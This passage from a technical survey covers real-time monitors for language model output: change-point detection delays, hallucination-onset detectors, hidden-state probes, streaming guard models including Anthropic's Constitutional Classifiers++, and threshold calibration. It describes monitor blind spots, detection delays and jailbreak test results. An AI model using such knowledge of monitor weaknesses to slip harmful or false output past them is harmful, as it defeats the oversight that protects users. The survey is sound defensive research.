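CUSUM shows where the formula comes from. In acceptable text, a CUSUM that adds up log-likelihood ratios takes at least $e^h$ tokens on average to reach a threshold of $h$, so a threshold of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, gives an ARL of at least 100. After the onset, each token adds $D$ nats on average, so the sum needs about $4.6/D$ tokens to reach the threshold. The bound means that no other rule can raise the alarm much sooner when false alarms are rare.

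If the scores are normally distributed and their mean shifts by $\mu$ standard deviations, $D$ is $\mu^2/2$. At an ARL of 100, the minimum delay is about 9 tokens for a shift of one standard deviation and 37 for a shift of half a standard deviation. Reducing false alarms to one per 10,000 tokens only doubles these delays, because the minimum delay is proportional to the logarithm of the ARL.

Normalised entropy differs by 0.64 standard deviations between PRISM's leaked and clean outputs. If individual tokens were independent and differed by the same amount, a monitor using only entropy would need about 23 tokens to detect a leak, by which time a typical credential would be complete.

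### Delay on RAGTruth

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Igor Itkin) applies this theory to false statements in RAGTruth. The test set has 2,700 responses, 943 of which contain at least one false passage. The detectors use 33 signals for each token, which in this study is a whole word, including text statistics, log-probabilities and estimates of whether the source document supports each sentence. In the training data, the probability that the next word is false is 0.004 after a correct word and 0.907 after a false one, so a false passage lasts about 11 words on average.

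Itkin estimated $D$ at 3.5 nats by fitting a separate bell curve to each signal in correct and in false text. At one false alarm per 100 words, Lorden's bound is then

$$\frac{\ln 100}{3.5} = 1.3 \text{ words}$$

The five detectors were much slower. Two of them score each word separately, one with a linear formula and the other with decision trees. Another two use a forward-only GRU, one applying a threshold to its score at each word and the other adding up the scores with CUSUM. The last, a CUSUM built on the fitted bell curves, took about 41 words. The table shows the average delay in words for the other four, with recall, the share of onsets they caught, in brackets.

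| Detector | One false alarm per 50 words | Per 100 words | Per 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, each word separately | 30.7 (0.35) | 30.8 (0.31) | 35.9 (0.20) |
| Decision trees, each word separately | 14.4 (0.38) | 17.9 (0.40) | 21.4 (0.33) |
| GRU with a threshold | 11.2 (0.26) | 13.4 (0.30) | 14.0 (0.27) |
| GRU with CUSUM | 9.0 (0.19) | 11.5 (0.24) | 13.3 (0.32) |
| Lorden's bound | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

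These delays cover only the onsets that each detector caught, so a detector that misses the difficult ones can look faster than it is. Suppose detector A catches two of ten onsets, each after 2 words, while detector B catches the same two equally fast and four more after 20 words each. B is never slower than A, yet its average delay is 14 words and A's is 2. If each miss counts as a delay of 60 words, the averages become about 32 words for B and 48 for A.

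Itkin also computed an average of this kind, counting each miss as a delay equal to the number of words left in the response, and got 56 to 66 words. Lorden's bound applies to all onsets, so this average is fairer to compare with it than the 11.5 words for the GRU with CUSUM. The average is more than 40 times the bound, but it somewhat overstates the delay because it treats an alarm before the onset as a miss, while Lorden's definition counts it as zero delay.

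In the table, recall for the GRU with CUSUM rises from 0.19 to 0.32 as false alarms become rarer, although a stricter threshold normally lowers recall. This is probably because the stricter threshold prevents some early alarms that would have made a detection count as a miss.

A catch can also come late, because any alarm after the onset counts, even if the false passage ended long before. Random alarms can therefore produce many catches, so *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors with them. The RAGTruth study does not, but we can estimate the comparison. In a 120-word response with its onset halfway through, a monitor that raises an alarm at random on one word in 100 would catch the onset 25 per cent of the time, after 26 words on average. The linear detector, with a recall of 0.31 and a delay of 30.8 words, is hardly better. The GRU with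 CUSUM has about the same recall as the random monitor, but less than half the delay.

### What makes a detector faster

At one false alarm per 100 words, the GRU with CUSUM raises the alarm 19.3 words sooner than the linear detector. Itkin split this gain into three steps by changing one part of the detector at a time.

| Change | Words saved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees instead of a linear formula | 12.9 | 8.8 to 17.0 |
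| Adding up the scores with CUSUM | 4.5 | 1.8 to 7.1 |
| GRU instead of decision trees | 1.9 | −1.0 to 4.7 |

Two thirds of the gain comes from scoring each word better. Accumulation has a smaller but reliable effect, and raised the alarm 3.4 words earlier on average when Itkin retrained the detectors with five random seeds. The benefit of the GRU's wider context is too small to distinguish from noise. Some of the differences may also arise because each detector catches a different set of onsets.

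Rescaling the score cannot make CUSUM faster. If $Y$ is the score minus the slack, the delay is roughly

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \text{ARL}}{\omega\,\mathbb{E}_1[Y]}, \qquad \text{where } \mathbb{E}_0[e^{\omega Y}] = 1$$

The factor $\omega$ converts the score into nats of evidence. If an operator doubles every score and the slack, $\mathbb{E}_1[Y]$ doubles and $\omega$ halves, so their product stays the same. If the operator also doubles the threshold, the alarms come at the same words. Scaling a detector's scores up or down by a constant factor therefore doesn't help.

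For the GRU, the product is 0.95 × 0.82, or 0.78 nats per word, compared with an estimated 3.5 nats in the signals. A nonlinear transformation can change this product, but the one Itkin tried raised it only to 0.87. Training the network to vary less on correct text didn't help, because the difference between correct and false words shrank along with the noise. A new signal based on whether five resampled answers contradicted the sentence didn't help either.

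An error in the 3.5-nat estimate may explain part of the shortfall. If the bell curves behind that estimate were accurate, the CUSUM built on them should come close to the bound, but it took 41 words. A second estimate that did not assume bell curves gave 2.8 nats, which raises the bound only to 1.6 words. Both estimates treat neighbouring words as independent, although the GRU's scores for neighbouring words in correct text have a correlation of 0.94. With the GRU's 0.78 nats, the predicted delay is 5.9 words if the correlation is ignored and 126 words with the standard correction for it. The measured delay of 11.5 words is between these predictions, so the theory is only a rough guide for passages this short.

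### Accuracy over all words

In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) used the same 33 signals to classify every word in RAGTruth as correct or false. A bidirectional GRU reached an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.730 for a linear detector. Word order accounted for 44 per cent of this gain, nonlinear scoring of single words for 32 per cent, and combining words without regard to order for the rest.

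Context helps much more here than in the onset study because false words come in runs, so a network that finds one clear error can also mark the words around it. This raises accuracy over all words but does not detect the onset any sooner. The two-way network also uses later text, and a forward-only version reached 0.802.

A more accurate classifier can be worse at finding onsets. When Itkin tested whether detectors marked an onset to within three words, the two-way GRU found 30 per cent of onsets, while the linear detector found 52 per cent but made more false marks. A convolutional network had a higher F1 than the GRU, 0.208 against 0.196, despite a lower AUROC over all words.

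Some of the 33 signals could not be computed as each word is generated, because they depend on later text. One divides a word's position by the final length of the response. Seven others measure whether the source document supports the whole sentence, and assign the result to every word in it, including the first. The onset study takes its signals from this system, so even its forward-only detectors probably had some information about later words. If so, delays in live use would be longer.

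The log-probabilities are also limited because they come from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that did not write the responses. TinyLlama's entropy alone reached an AUROC of only 0.551, compared with 0.641 for the best single signal, which measures a drop in support from the source document. The RAGTruth delays are therefore weak evidence of how fast a monitor could react using only the writing model's own probabilities. They also come from a single collection of responses by six older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

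### When the bound applies

The simple form of Lorden's bound assumes independent signals whose distribution changes once and then stays the same. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) suggests a different model for monitoring deployed systems, in which signals depend on what came before and their distribution can keep shifting after the change begins. Xie and colleagues describe a version of the bound for dependent signals that uses the distribution of each signal given all earlier ones, but the average evidence per observation must settle to a constant.

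False passages are often too short for a monitor to wait for several tokens before raising an alarm. Itkin found that about half of those in RAGTruth last no more than five words. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* reports that entropy's AUROC was near 0.8 for the first token of a false passage but only slightly above 0.5 for later ones, so a monitor that misses the first token may gain little by waiting for more.

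After the passage, the text may be correct again, and the CUSUM then falls back towards zero. Xie and colleagues treat detecting such temporary changes as a separate problem. They also report that, for a given false-alarm rate, a threshold on the likelihood ratio of the current observation maximises the chance of an alarm at the moment of change. This method suits a signal concentrated at the onset, while CUSUM is better when the evidence builds up slowly.

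Dependence also makes the run length predicted from a threshold unreliable. In *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) revised their earlier detector to score overlapping windows of 64 tokens, with a new window every 32 tokens. In theory, their threshold of 11.4 should give an average run of at least 92,000 windows before a false alarm. Yet 3 of 62 healthy responses set off an alarm, although all 62 together contained fewer than 39,000 windows. They therefore treat the threshold as an empirical setting. They don't measure delay, but the spacing of the windows alone can delay an alarm by up to 31 tokens.

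### Invented names

False names, dates and citations have clearer boundaries than other false statements. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag them as a model writes. A probe is a small classifier that computes a score from the model's hidden state at each token. Claude 4 Sonnet produced the training labels by searching the web for each name or date in the responses. A human annotator agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of 50 labels.

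On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the simplest probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for entropy. A probe trained along with small additions to the model's layers reached 0.90. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of genuine names and dates, this second probe caught 72 per cent of the invented ones, compared with 30 per cent for entropy.

These figures don't measure delay, because Obeso and colleagues score each name by its highest-scoring token. An alarm on the last token of a long citation counts as much as one on the first. Sometimes the last token is the earliest an alarm could be raised. In "born in 2002", the label covers the whole phrase, but the error may lie only in the final digits. A delay measured from the start of the label would then include tokens that contained no error.

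The researchers also tested halting on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When any token's score crossed a threshold, the system stopped and gave a reply such as "I don't know". Without the monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80 per cent of the questions, and fewer than 30 per cent of those answers were correct. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but meaningfully reducing false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. A few tokens of delay matter little in this test because the system replaces the whole answer, but they matter more when the reader has already seen the name.

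### Repetition loops

Delays can be much longer for repetition loops. De Negri and colleagues measured these delays in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using thresholds chosen to flag at most 5 per cent of healthy responses in the validation data. They counted a loop as starting at the first token of the text that later repeats, so a monitor that looks for repetition cannot avoid some delay.

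| Signal | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low average entropy | 536 | 964 | 496 |
| Low average surprisal | 400 | 945 | 347 |
| Repeated phrases | 187 | 156 | 156 |

The table shows the median number of tokens from the start of a loop to the first alarm, among the loops that each method caught. Counting repeated phrases was at least twice as fast as waiting for high model confidence, although it caught only 81 per cent of loops on Llama.

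The usual accuracy measures barely reflect these delays. On Apertus, low entropy had an AUROC of 0.997 for separating looping responses from healthy ones, even though its median alarm came 536 tokens late. A rule that raised an alarm only when a response hit the 4,096-token limit scored 0.999.

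## Output probabilities compared with hidden states and guard models

Some of the best results so far came from signals other than the model's probabilities. Phrase counts detected loops sooner than low entropy did, and a probe on hidden states detected more invented names. An operator who has access to such signals has to decide whether the probabilities are good enough to use alone.

Schirmer and colleagues compared a verifier with token log-probabilities for detecting wrong answers to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions step by step and solved 26 per cent of the problems. The verifier was a separate model with 7 billion parameters that estimated whether each step was correct. The log-probability monitor scored each step by the lowest log-probability of any token in it, which was the most informative way they found to combine a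 step's tokens. When each monitor wrongly flagged about 30 per cent of correct solutions, the verifier caught more than 90 per cent of the wrong ones and the log-probability monitor caught about 50 per cent.

A monitor that flagged 30 per cent of solutions at random would catch 30 per cent of the wrong ones, so log-probability is better than guessing, but not by much. Across 1,000 Mistral solutions, the verifier and the log-probability monitor would each interrupt about 78 of the 260 correct ones. The verifier would catch at least 666 of the 740 wrong ones, and the log-probability monitor about 370.

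Measures computed from the whole distribution did about as well as log-probability, so a different measure of uncertainty probably wouldn't close the gap. Training the monitor might narrow it. The verifier's developers trained it to judge steps, whereas the log-probability monitor had only a threshold, and HALT shows that a detector can learn a lot from the order of the log-probabilities. The verifier is about as large as Mistral and has to process every step, so it roughly doubles the computation.

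### Scoring the hidden states

A monitor that uses hidden states avoids most of this overhead because the model has already computed them. It can also read earlier layers, where signs of harm may be clearer than in the output probabilities. Nikolenko and colleagues found this for the entropy trends they measured.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, attach a recurrent network with 20 million parameters to a language model and leave the model itself unchanged. Before the answer starts, the network condenses the prompt's hidden states into a starting memory. For each new token, it takes the hidden state from an intermediate layer, compresses it and updates the memory with the same kind of gates as a GRU. It then moves the memory slightly further in the direction it has just changed:

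$$s_t = \hat s_t + \Delta\,(\hat s_t - s_{t-1})$$

Here $\hat s_t$ is the updated memory and $s_{t-1}$ the previous one. A linear layer converts $s_t$ into a risk score, and the first token that the network classifies as harmful triggers the alarm. Li, Wu and colleagues added the extra movement to anticipate rising risk, but $\Delta$ is 1/2048 in use, so it enlarges each change in the memory by only 0.05 per cent and can hardly make an alarm earlier.

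Training is harder, because labels usually apply to whole responses. If every token of a harmful response counts as harmful, the network learns to flag harmless openings. Kelp's training therefore treats the first ten tokens of every response as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole response. In between, it penalises frequent changes in the score and any fall in risk. As a result, Kelp learns to disregard the opening tokens that ProbGuard uses for its forecasts.

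Kelp's recurrent network and its training method work well only together. On responses to prompts from WildGuard, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests, a simple probe had an F1 of 0.50 when it checked every token. The network alone raised this to 0.51, the training method alone lowered it to 0.41, and the two together raised it to 0.83. When Qwen3-8B wrote 1,024 tokens, Kelp added 0.42 milliseconds per token, increasing the generation time by 1.9 per cent.

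Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, estimate the onset from the monitor's own scores instead of fixing it in advance. In the first round of training, every token of a harmful response has a target of 1. In later rounds the target is

$$q_t = \beta + (1-\beta)\,c_t$$

where $c_t$ is the share of the total rise in risk that the previous round placed at or before token $t$, and $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0 over the rounds. Suppose the risk rose by 0.1 at token 50 and by 0.3 at token 80. Then $c_t$ is 0 before token 50, 0.25 up to token 79 and 1 from token 80. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the targets are 0.25, 0.44 and 1. Harmless responses keep a target of 0 throughout.

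The refined targets greatly reduced false alarms. On responses to prompts from S-Eval, another safety dataset, a version of ADTGuard that kept the target at 1 stopped 137 of 467 harmless responses and missed 10 of 533 harmful ones. With the refined targets, ADTGuard stopped 38 harmless responses and missed 31 harmful ones. The false-alarm rate per response fell from 29 to 8 per cent, while the share of harmful responses caught fell by 4 percentage points.

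ADTGuard also selects four layers to read at each token. This mattered less than the targets, since reading a single layer reduced F1 only from 93.6 to 91.9 out of 100. The monitor added 2.33 milliseconds per token to Qwen3-8B, or 12.4 per cent, on different hardware from Kelp's.

### Finding harmful features without token labels

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no token-level targets. It takes the hidden states of Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a guard model that normally judges complete text, and passes them through a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as a type of crime.

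To find the features associated with harm, they take complete responses with known labels and record each feature's highest activation anywhere in the response. They then score feature $j$ by how well it separates the two groups:

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_j^{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{harmful}} + \sigma_j^{\text{harmless}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of these maximum activations and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. A feature with means of 4 and 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1 gets a score of 1. A noisier feature with means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 2 gets 0.25. NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. While text is being written, the risk at token $t$ is

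$$c_t = \sum_j s_j\, v_{j,t}$$

where $v_{j,t}$ is the activation of feature $j$ at that token. If the two example features have activations of 3 and 4, the risk is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25, or 4. An alarm follows as soon as the risk exceeds a threshold.

Fang and colleagues call the method training-free because operators can reuse published autoencoders, but they trained one themselves for their main tests. Those tests also required running an 8-billion-parameter guard model, so the method needed much more computation than Kelp. Features from the ordinary Qwen3-8B gave F1 scores of about 80 to 85, which suggests that an operator could apply the method to the hidden states of the model that writes the text.

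NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three sets of responses, compared with 77.0 for the next best guard that checks text as it is generated, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. The whole lead comes from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and Qwen3Guard scored 63.7. On the other two, NExT-Guard averaged 82.1 and Qwen3Guard 83.7. No guard in the comparison except NExT-Guard scored above 64 on SafeRLHF, so NExT-Guard may simply have matched that dataset's definition of harm better.

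### Guard models trained on unfinished text

The streaming content monitor takes only the text as input, and its behaviour depends heavily on the word labels in FineHarm, its training data. To create these labels, Li, Sheng and colleagues had a language model judge whether each sentence of a response was harmful. In the harmful sentences, they labelled content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the rest as harmless. About a third of the words in harmful responses are labelled harmful. They had first tried to find harmful words by comparing the probabilities from an uncensored and a safety-trained version of the same model, but the labels were poor.

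An extra training term rewards consistency between the monitor's scores for individual tokens and its score for the whole response:

$$P = 1 - c_{\text{response}} + c_{\text{response}}\,c_{\max}$$

Here $c_{\text{response}}$ is the predicted probability that the response is harmful and $c_{\max}$ is the highest token score. If these are 0.9 and 0.2, $P$ is only 0.28, so training pushes the monitor to score at least one token as more harmful or to lower its score for the response. Only the token scorer is used after training.

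Training on fragments mainly reduces false alarms. When Li, Sheng and colleagues ran an ordinary 7-billion-parameter classifier on unfinished responses, it stopped 37 per cent of the harmless ones. The streaming content monitor of the same size stopped 2.3 per cent, and both caught 97 to 98 per cent of harmful responses. The smallest monitor, with 0.5 billion parameters, stopped 3.9 per cent of harmless responses and caught 95 per cent of harmful ones.

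Raising the limit for stopping a response from 1 harmful token to 10 increased the share of correct alarms from about 84 to 98 per cent but reduced power from about 99 to 91 per cent. The count of harmful tokens never resets, so a long harmless response has more chances to reach the limit by mistake. FineHarm is a weak test of this problem because its harmless responses average 216 words, compared with 416 for harmful ones.

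Qwen3Guard-Stream handles isolated errors better, because it raises an alarm only when it flags two tokens in a row. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it classifies every token as safe, unsafe or controversial. To find where a training response became unsafe, its developers cut the text after each token and had several models continue it. If at least 85 per cent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, a large model then judged whether the text so far was already unsafe. The developers marked the first token that met both conditions as the starting point and gave it and all later tokens the response's label.

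The second condition is needed because the first measures what is likely to follow. After a request for bomb-making instructions, "Sure, here are the steps" may lead to harmful text almost every time, even though those words contain nothing dangerous.

Qwen3Guard-Stream loses little accuracy by judging incomplete text. Its three sizes averaged F1 scores of 79.2 to 81.8 on English responses, compared with 82.0 to 83.9 for versions that judge complete responses. But like the streaming content monitor, it requires a second language model to process every token. ProbGuard's checks also need a second language model, and took 13 to 36 milliseconds each.

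Wei and colleagues trained both kinds of monitor on data from the same source and tested them on the same responses. The table shows F1 scores out of 100. A response was classified as harmful if any check during it raised an alarm.

| Test data | Kelp | ADTGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Eval prompts, new responses | 88.3 | 93.6 | 92.8 |
| WildGuard prompts, new responses | 60.1 | 85.9 | 80.8 |
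| Aegis 2.0 | 49.8 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| BeaverTails | 83.2 | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| WildGuard, original responses | 57.5 | 73.9 | 78.3 |

ADTGuard has only 16 million parameters of its own, but it scored higher than the guard model on four of the five datasets. A separate guard model is therefore not necessarily more accurate than a small monitor with access to hidden states.

Kelp's results are less reliable. Kelp scored 83.3 in its developers' reported test, which used new responses to WildGuard prompts and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B that wrote them. It scored 60.1 when Wei and colleagues passed such responses through the base version, which lacks that tuning. They also trained Kelp for one pass through the data and ADTGuard for five, so the difference between the two designs may be smaller than the table suggests.

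### Alarms before the harmful text

Wei and colleagues describe a test case in which a user asks for euphemistic ways to ridicule someone's weight. ADTGuard stopped the answer at token 105, after four insults had reached the user, and prevented six more. In the F1 score, this counts as a successful detection, the same as an alarm before the first insult would.

The streaming content monitor usually stops much earlier. It caught about half of harmful responses within the first 10 per cent of their tokens and more than 80 per cent within the first 30 per cent. The harmful words in FineHarm are spread fairly evenly through the responses, so the first tenth of an average harmful response contains about 14 of them. An alarm there may therefore come after the labelled onset rather than predict it.

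Fang and colleagues compared alarms with the onset more directly. They selected 300 responses in which the harmful passages were easy to locate, and human annotators marked the tokens with explicitly harmful content, the first of which was the onset. The positions of NExT-Guard's alarms were distributed similarly to those of the onsets, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and the streaming content monitor tended to stop earlier, before any harmful content had appeared.

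Fang and colleagues conclude that training on token labels makes guards overreact to keywords. The test can't establish this, because every response eventually became harmful, and a guard that correctly predicted this would also stop early. The annotators' definition of the onset of harm may also be stricter than the one in the guards' training data. FineHarm, for instance, labels an ordinary verb as harmful if it appears early in a harmful sentence.

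The match between NExT-Guard's alarms and the onsets is also weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison shows the distribution of positions over all 300 responses, but not the distance between alarm and onset within each response. If one response becomes harmful after 20 per cent of its text and another after 80 per cent, an alarm at 80 per cent in the first and 20 per cent in the second would give a perfect match, although the first alarm would be far too late and the second far too early.

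Li, Sheng and colleagues offer some evidence that the streaming content monitor can anticipate harmful text. In one response, the model first explains that poaching is illegal and damaging, then writes "However" and gives instructions for it. The monitor reacted to "However", which is not a sensitive word, though it could have relied partly on the prompt.

In another example, ADTGuard allowed a 424-token discussion of online violence to finish, and its risk score never exceeded 0.004, even at phrases such as "violent rhetoric". But Wei and colleagues chose this case and the one about ridicule from six candidates to illustrate successful behaviour, so the two cases don't show how often the monitor assesses such text correctly.

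A better test would use the method used to label Qwen3Guard's data. At each alarm, the writing model would produce many continuations from the same point. The alarm would be a good forecast if nine in ten became harmful. If only one in ten did, the monitor would probably have reacted to the wording or the request. Stopping early does little damage when the rest of the answer would have been harmful, so the operator mainly needs to know how often the monitor stops harmless answers on the same evidence.

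### A streaming classifier at Anthropic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe computes a score at every token from the hidden states of all layers, and only suspicious exchanges go to a guard model, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the guard model's score.

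The probe's training deals with the problem of whole-response labels in another way. It averages the scores over 16 tokens and then weights the training error at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{\bar z_i/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score before its conversion to a probability, and $\tau$ is 1. For three positions with scores of −3, 0 and 3, the weights are 0.002, 0.047 and 0.950. If the response is harmful, the probe can give the harmless opening a low score almost without penalty. If it is harmless, a single confident alarm dominates the error, which suits a system where one alarm stops the answer.

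Cunningham and colleagues calculate that probing every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter guard model. The probe also makes different mistakes from the guard. The probe's and guard's scores on jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than those of two guard models, and combining the probe and guard caught more attacks than either did alone. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

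Anthropic ran the system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without applying them to users. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries, and the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the guard model. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 per cent.

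The probe accounts for little of the improvement in refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073 per cent of production traffic, and two intermediate designs without a probe refused slightly under 0.04 per cent. The main gain was a reduction in computation. The final system added 3.5 per cent as much computation as the rebuilt older design, compared with 27.8 per cent for a combination of a small and a larger guard model.

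Anthropic's newer system was harder to break than the older design. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. No tester found a jailbreak that got the newer system to answer all eight test questions in detail. Anthropic has full access to Claude's output probabilities, but neither part of the system uses them.

### Moving to a new model

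An operator who changes models must also replace the hidden-state monitor, because the new model's internal vectors have different meanings and often a different length. Li, Wu and colleagues found that the training responses can sometimes be reused. A monitor for Qwen3-8B worked almost as well when they trained it on responses from Qwen3-14B, but notably worse with responses from Llama-3.1-8B. Using responses from several other models narrowed the gap.

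Output probabilities are in principle easier to transfer to a new model than hidden states, since every model produces them, but HALT's F1 dropped on a second model, which shows that the patterns it learned don't carry over well. Guard models are the easiest to transfer because they need only text, though their accuracy can still change if the new model writes in a different style.

| | Output probabilities | Hidden states | Guard model or verifier |
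|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Log-probabilities, often only the top 20 | The model's internal vectors | Text only |
| Added cost | Almost none | 0.4 to 2.3 ms per token for Kelp and ADTGuard | A second language model at every token or step |
| Failures covered | Uncertain false statements; leaked secrets and loops with the help of text checks | Harmful answers and invented names | Harmful answers and reasoning errors |
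| Transfer to a new model | New thresholds, and new training for learned detectors | A new monitor, possibly trained on other models' responses | Usable immediately, after a check of its accuracy |

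## Setting thresholds and controlling false alarms

Whatever signal a monitor uses, its operator has to decide how high the risk score may go before the monitor acts. This is harder for a live monitor because it checks the score at every token. If false alarms were independent and had a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring at each token, the monitor would interrupt $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63 per cent, of acceptable 1,000-token responses. To interrupt only 5 per cent of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 19,500 tokens.

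A monitor that raises one false alarm per 100 words would interrupt about 70 per cent of correct 120-word responses, assuming the alarms are independent. This makes the detection delays in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* look less useful.

Alarms at neighbouring tokens are rarely independent. Suppose the score stays on the same side of the threshold for ten tokens at a time. A 1,000-token response then has 100 separate chances of a false alarm, and the rate per response falls from 63 to 9.5 per cent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the limits for any kind of dependence. If $p$ is the false-alarm rate per token and $n$ the number of tokens, the rate per response $R$ satisfies

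$$p \le R \le \min(1,\, np)$$

In this example, the limits are 0.1 and 100 per cent. The lower limit applies if all the false alarms fall in the same few responses, and the upper limit if every response contains exactly one. An operator therefore can't work out the rate per response from the rate per token, and has to measure it on whole responses. This requires only the highest score in each response, however strongly the tokens depend on each other, because a response sets off an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold.

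False alarms also add up over several responses. A monitor that wrongly flags 5 per cent of attempts will interrupt about 40 per cent of tasks that take ten independent attempts. The operator should count false alarms in the unit that matters to the user, such as a response, a conversation or a whole task.

### Thresholds from costs

The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. In this invented example, $r$ is the probability that the text is harmful. Passing the text causes a loss of 10 units if it is harmful and none if it is acceptable, so the expected loss is $10r$. Sanitising causes a loss of 1 unit if the text is acceptable, because it spoils a good answer, and 3 if it is harmful, because some of the harm remains, so the expected loss is $1+2r$. Halting causes a loss of 4 units if the text is acceptable and none if it is harmful, so the expected loss is $4(1-r)$.

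Passing and sanitising have the same expected loss when $10r = 1+2r$, so the boundary between them is at a probability of $r = 0.125$. Sanitising and halting have the same expected loss when $1+2r = 4(1-r)$, so the boundary between them is at $r = 0.5$.

| Probability of harm | Pass | Sanitise | Halt | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.8 | Pass |
| 0.125 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.5 | Pass or sanitise |
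| 0.30 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | Sanitise |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Sanitise or halt |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 | Halt |

If the fixed loss from sanitising rose from 1 unit to more than about 2.3, sanitising would never be the action with the lowest expected loss. A single boundary at 0.286 would then separate passing from halting.

### Checking that the score is a probability

These boundaries work only if $r$ is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 30 per cent of texts with a score of 0.3 are harmful. Many risk scores aren't calibrated, even if they run from zero to one. If a monitor gives a score of 0.6 to texts of which only 20 per cent are harmful, the rule halts them at an average cost of 3.2 units, although sanitising them would have cost 1.4. PRISM applies its thresholds to a weighted score, so an operator would have to check that score's calibration before using cost-based boundaries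 with it.

To check calibration, the operator groups labelled responses with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share of its responses that are harmful. If 400 responses have scores around 0.125, about 50 of them should be harmful. Random variation would usually leave the count between 37 and 63, so a count of 120 would show that the scores are far too low. If the scores rank responses correctly by risk but their values are wrong, isotonic regression can correct them by fitting the best curve that never falls as the score rises.

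The labelled responses must also contain harmful text in the same proportion as real traffic. Test sets are often about half harmful, while in a public service the share may be 1 per cent or less. If everything else stays the same, the odds of harm change in proportion to the overall odds:

$$\frac{r_{\text{live}}}{1-r_{\text{live}}} = \frac{r_{\text{test}}}{1-r_{\text{test}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{live}}/(1-\pi_{\text{live}})}{\pi_{\text{test}}/(1-\pi_{\text{test}})}$$

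Here $\pi$ is the overall share of harmful responses. A score of 0.5 that is accurate on a balanced test set corresponds to a 0.01 probability of harm when 1 per cent of traffic is harmful. This changes the right action in the cost example from halting to passing.

A live monitor acts the first time its score crosses a threshold, so the operator should also collect the responses at those first crossings and check how many turn out to be harmful. A score that is accurate on average over all tokens can still overstate the risk at its peaks.

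Calibration doesn't limit the false-alarm rate either. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a verifier that scores an AI agent's chance of completing its task. Scaled to 100,000 runs, the example has 99,000 runs that score 0.005 and 1,000 that score 0.5. Both scores are accurate, so 495 runs succeed in the first group and 500 in the second. If a monitor stops every run that scores 0.01 or less, 99.5 per cent of the runs it stops would have failed, as their score predicts. But it also stops 495 of the 995 runs that would have succeeded, which is a false-alarm rate of about 50 per cent.

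### Conformal risk control

An operator who wants to limit false alarms directly can use conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It works with any score, calibrated or not. Schirmer and colleagues apply it to live monitoring, and the procedure for a false-alarm target of 5 per cent per response is short:

1. Collect $n$ acceptable responses that the monitor's developers have not used for training. These form the calibration set.
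2. Run the monitor on each response and record its highest risk score.
3. For each possible threshold, count the number $k$ of calibration responses whose highest score exceeds it.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le 0.05$$

With 99 calibration responses, $k+1$ can be at most 5, so at most 4 of them may score above the threshold. The operator therefore sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of the 99 scores, and the monitor raises an alarm only when a score exceeds it.

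The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next response, which the method counts as a certain alarm. The guarantee holds because the next acceptable response, if it comes from the same source as the 99 calibration responses, is equally likely to take any rank when all 100 are ordered by their highest scores. It exceeds the fifth-highest calibration score only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5 in 100 chance.

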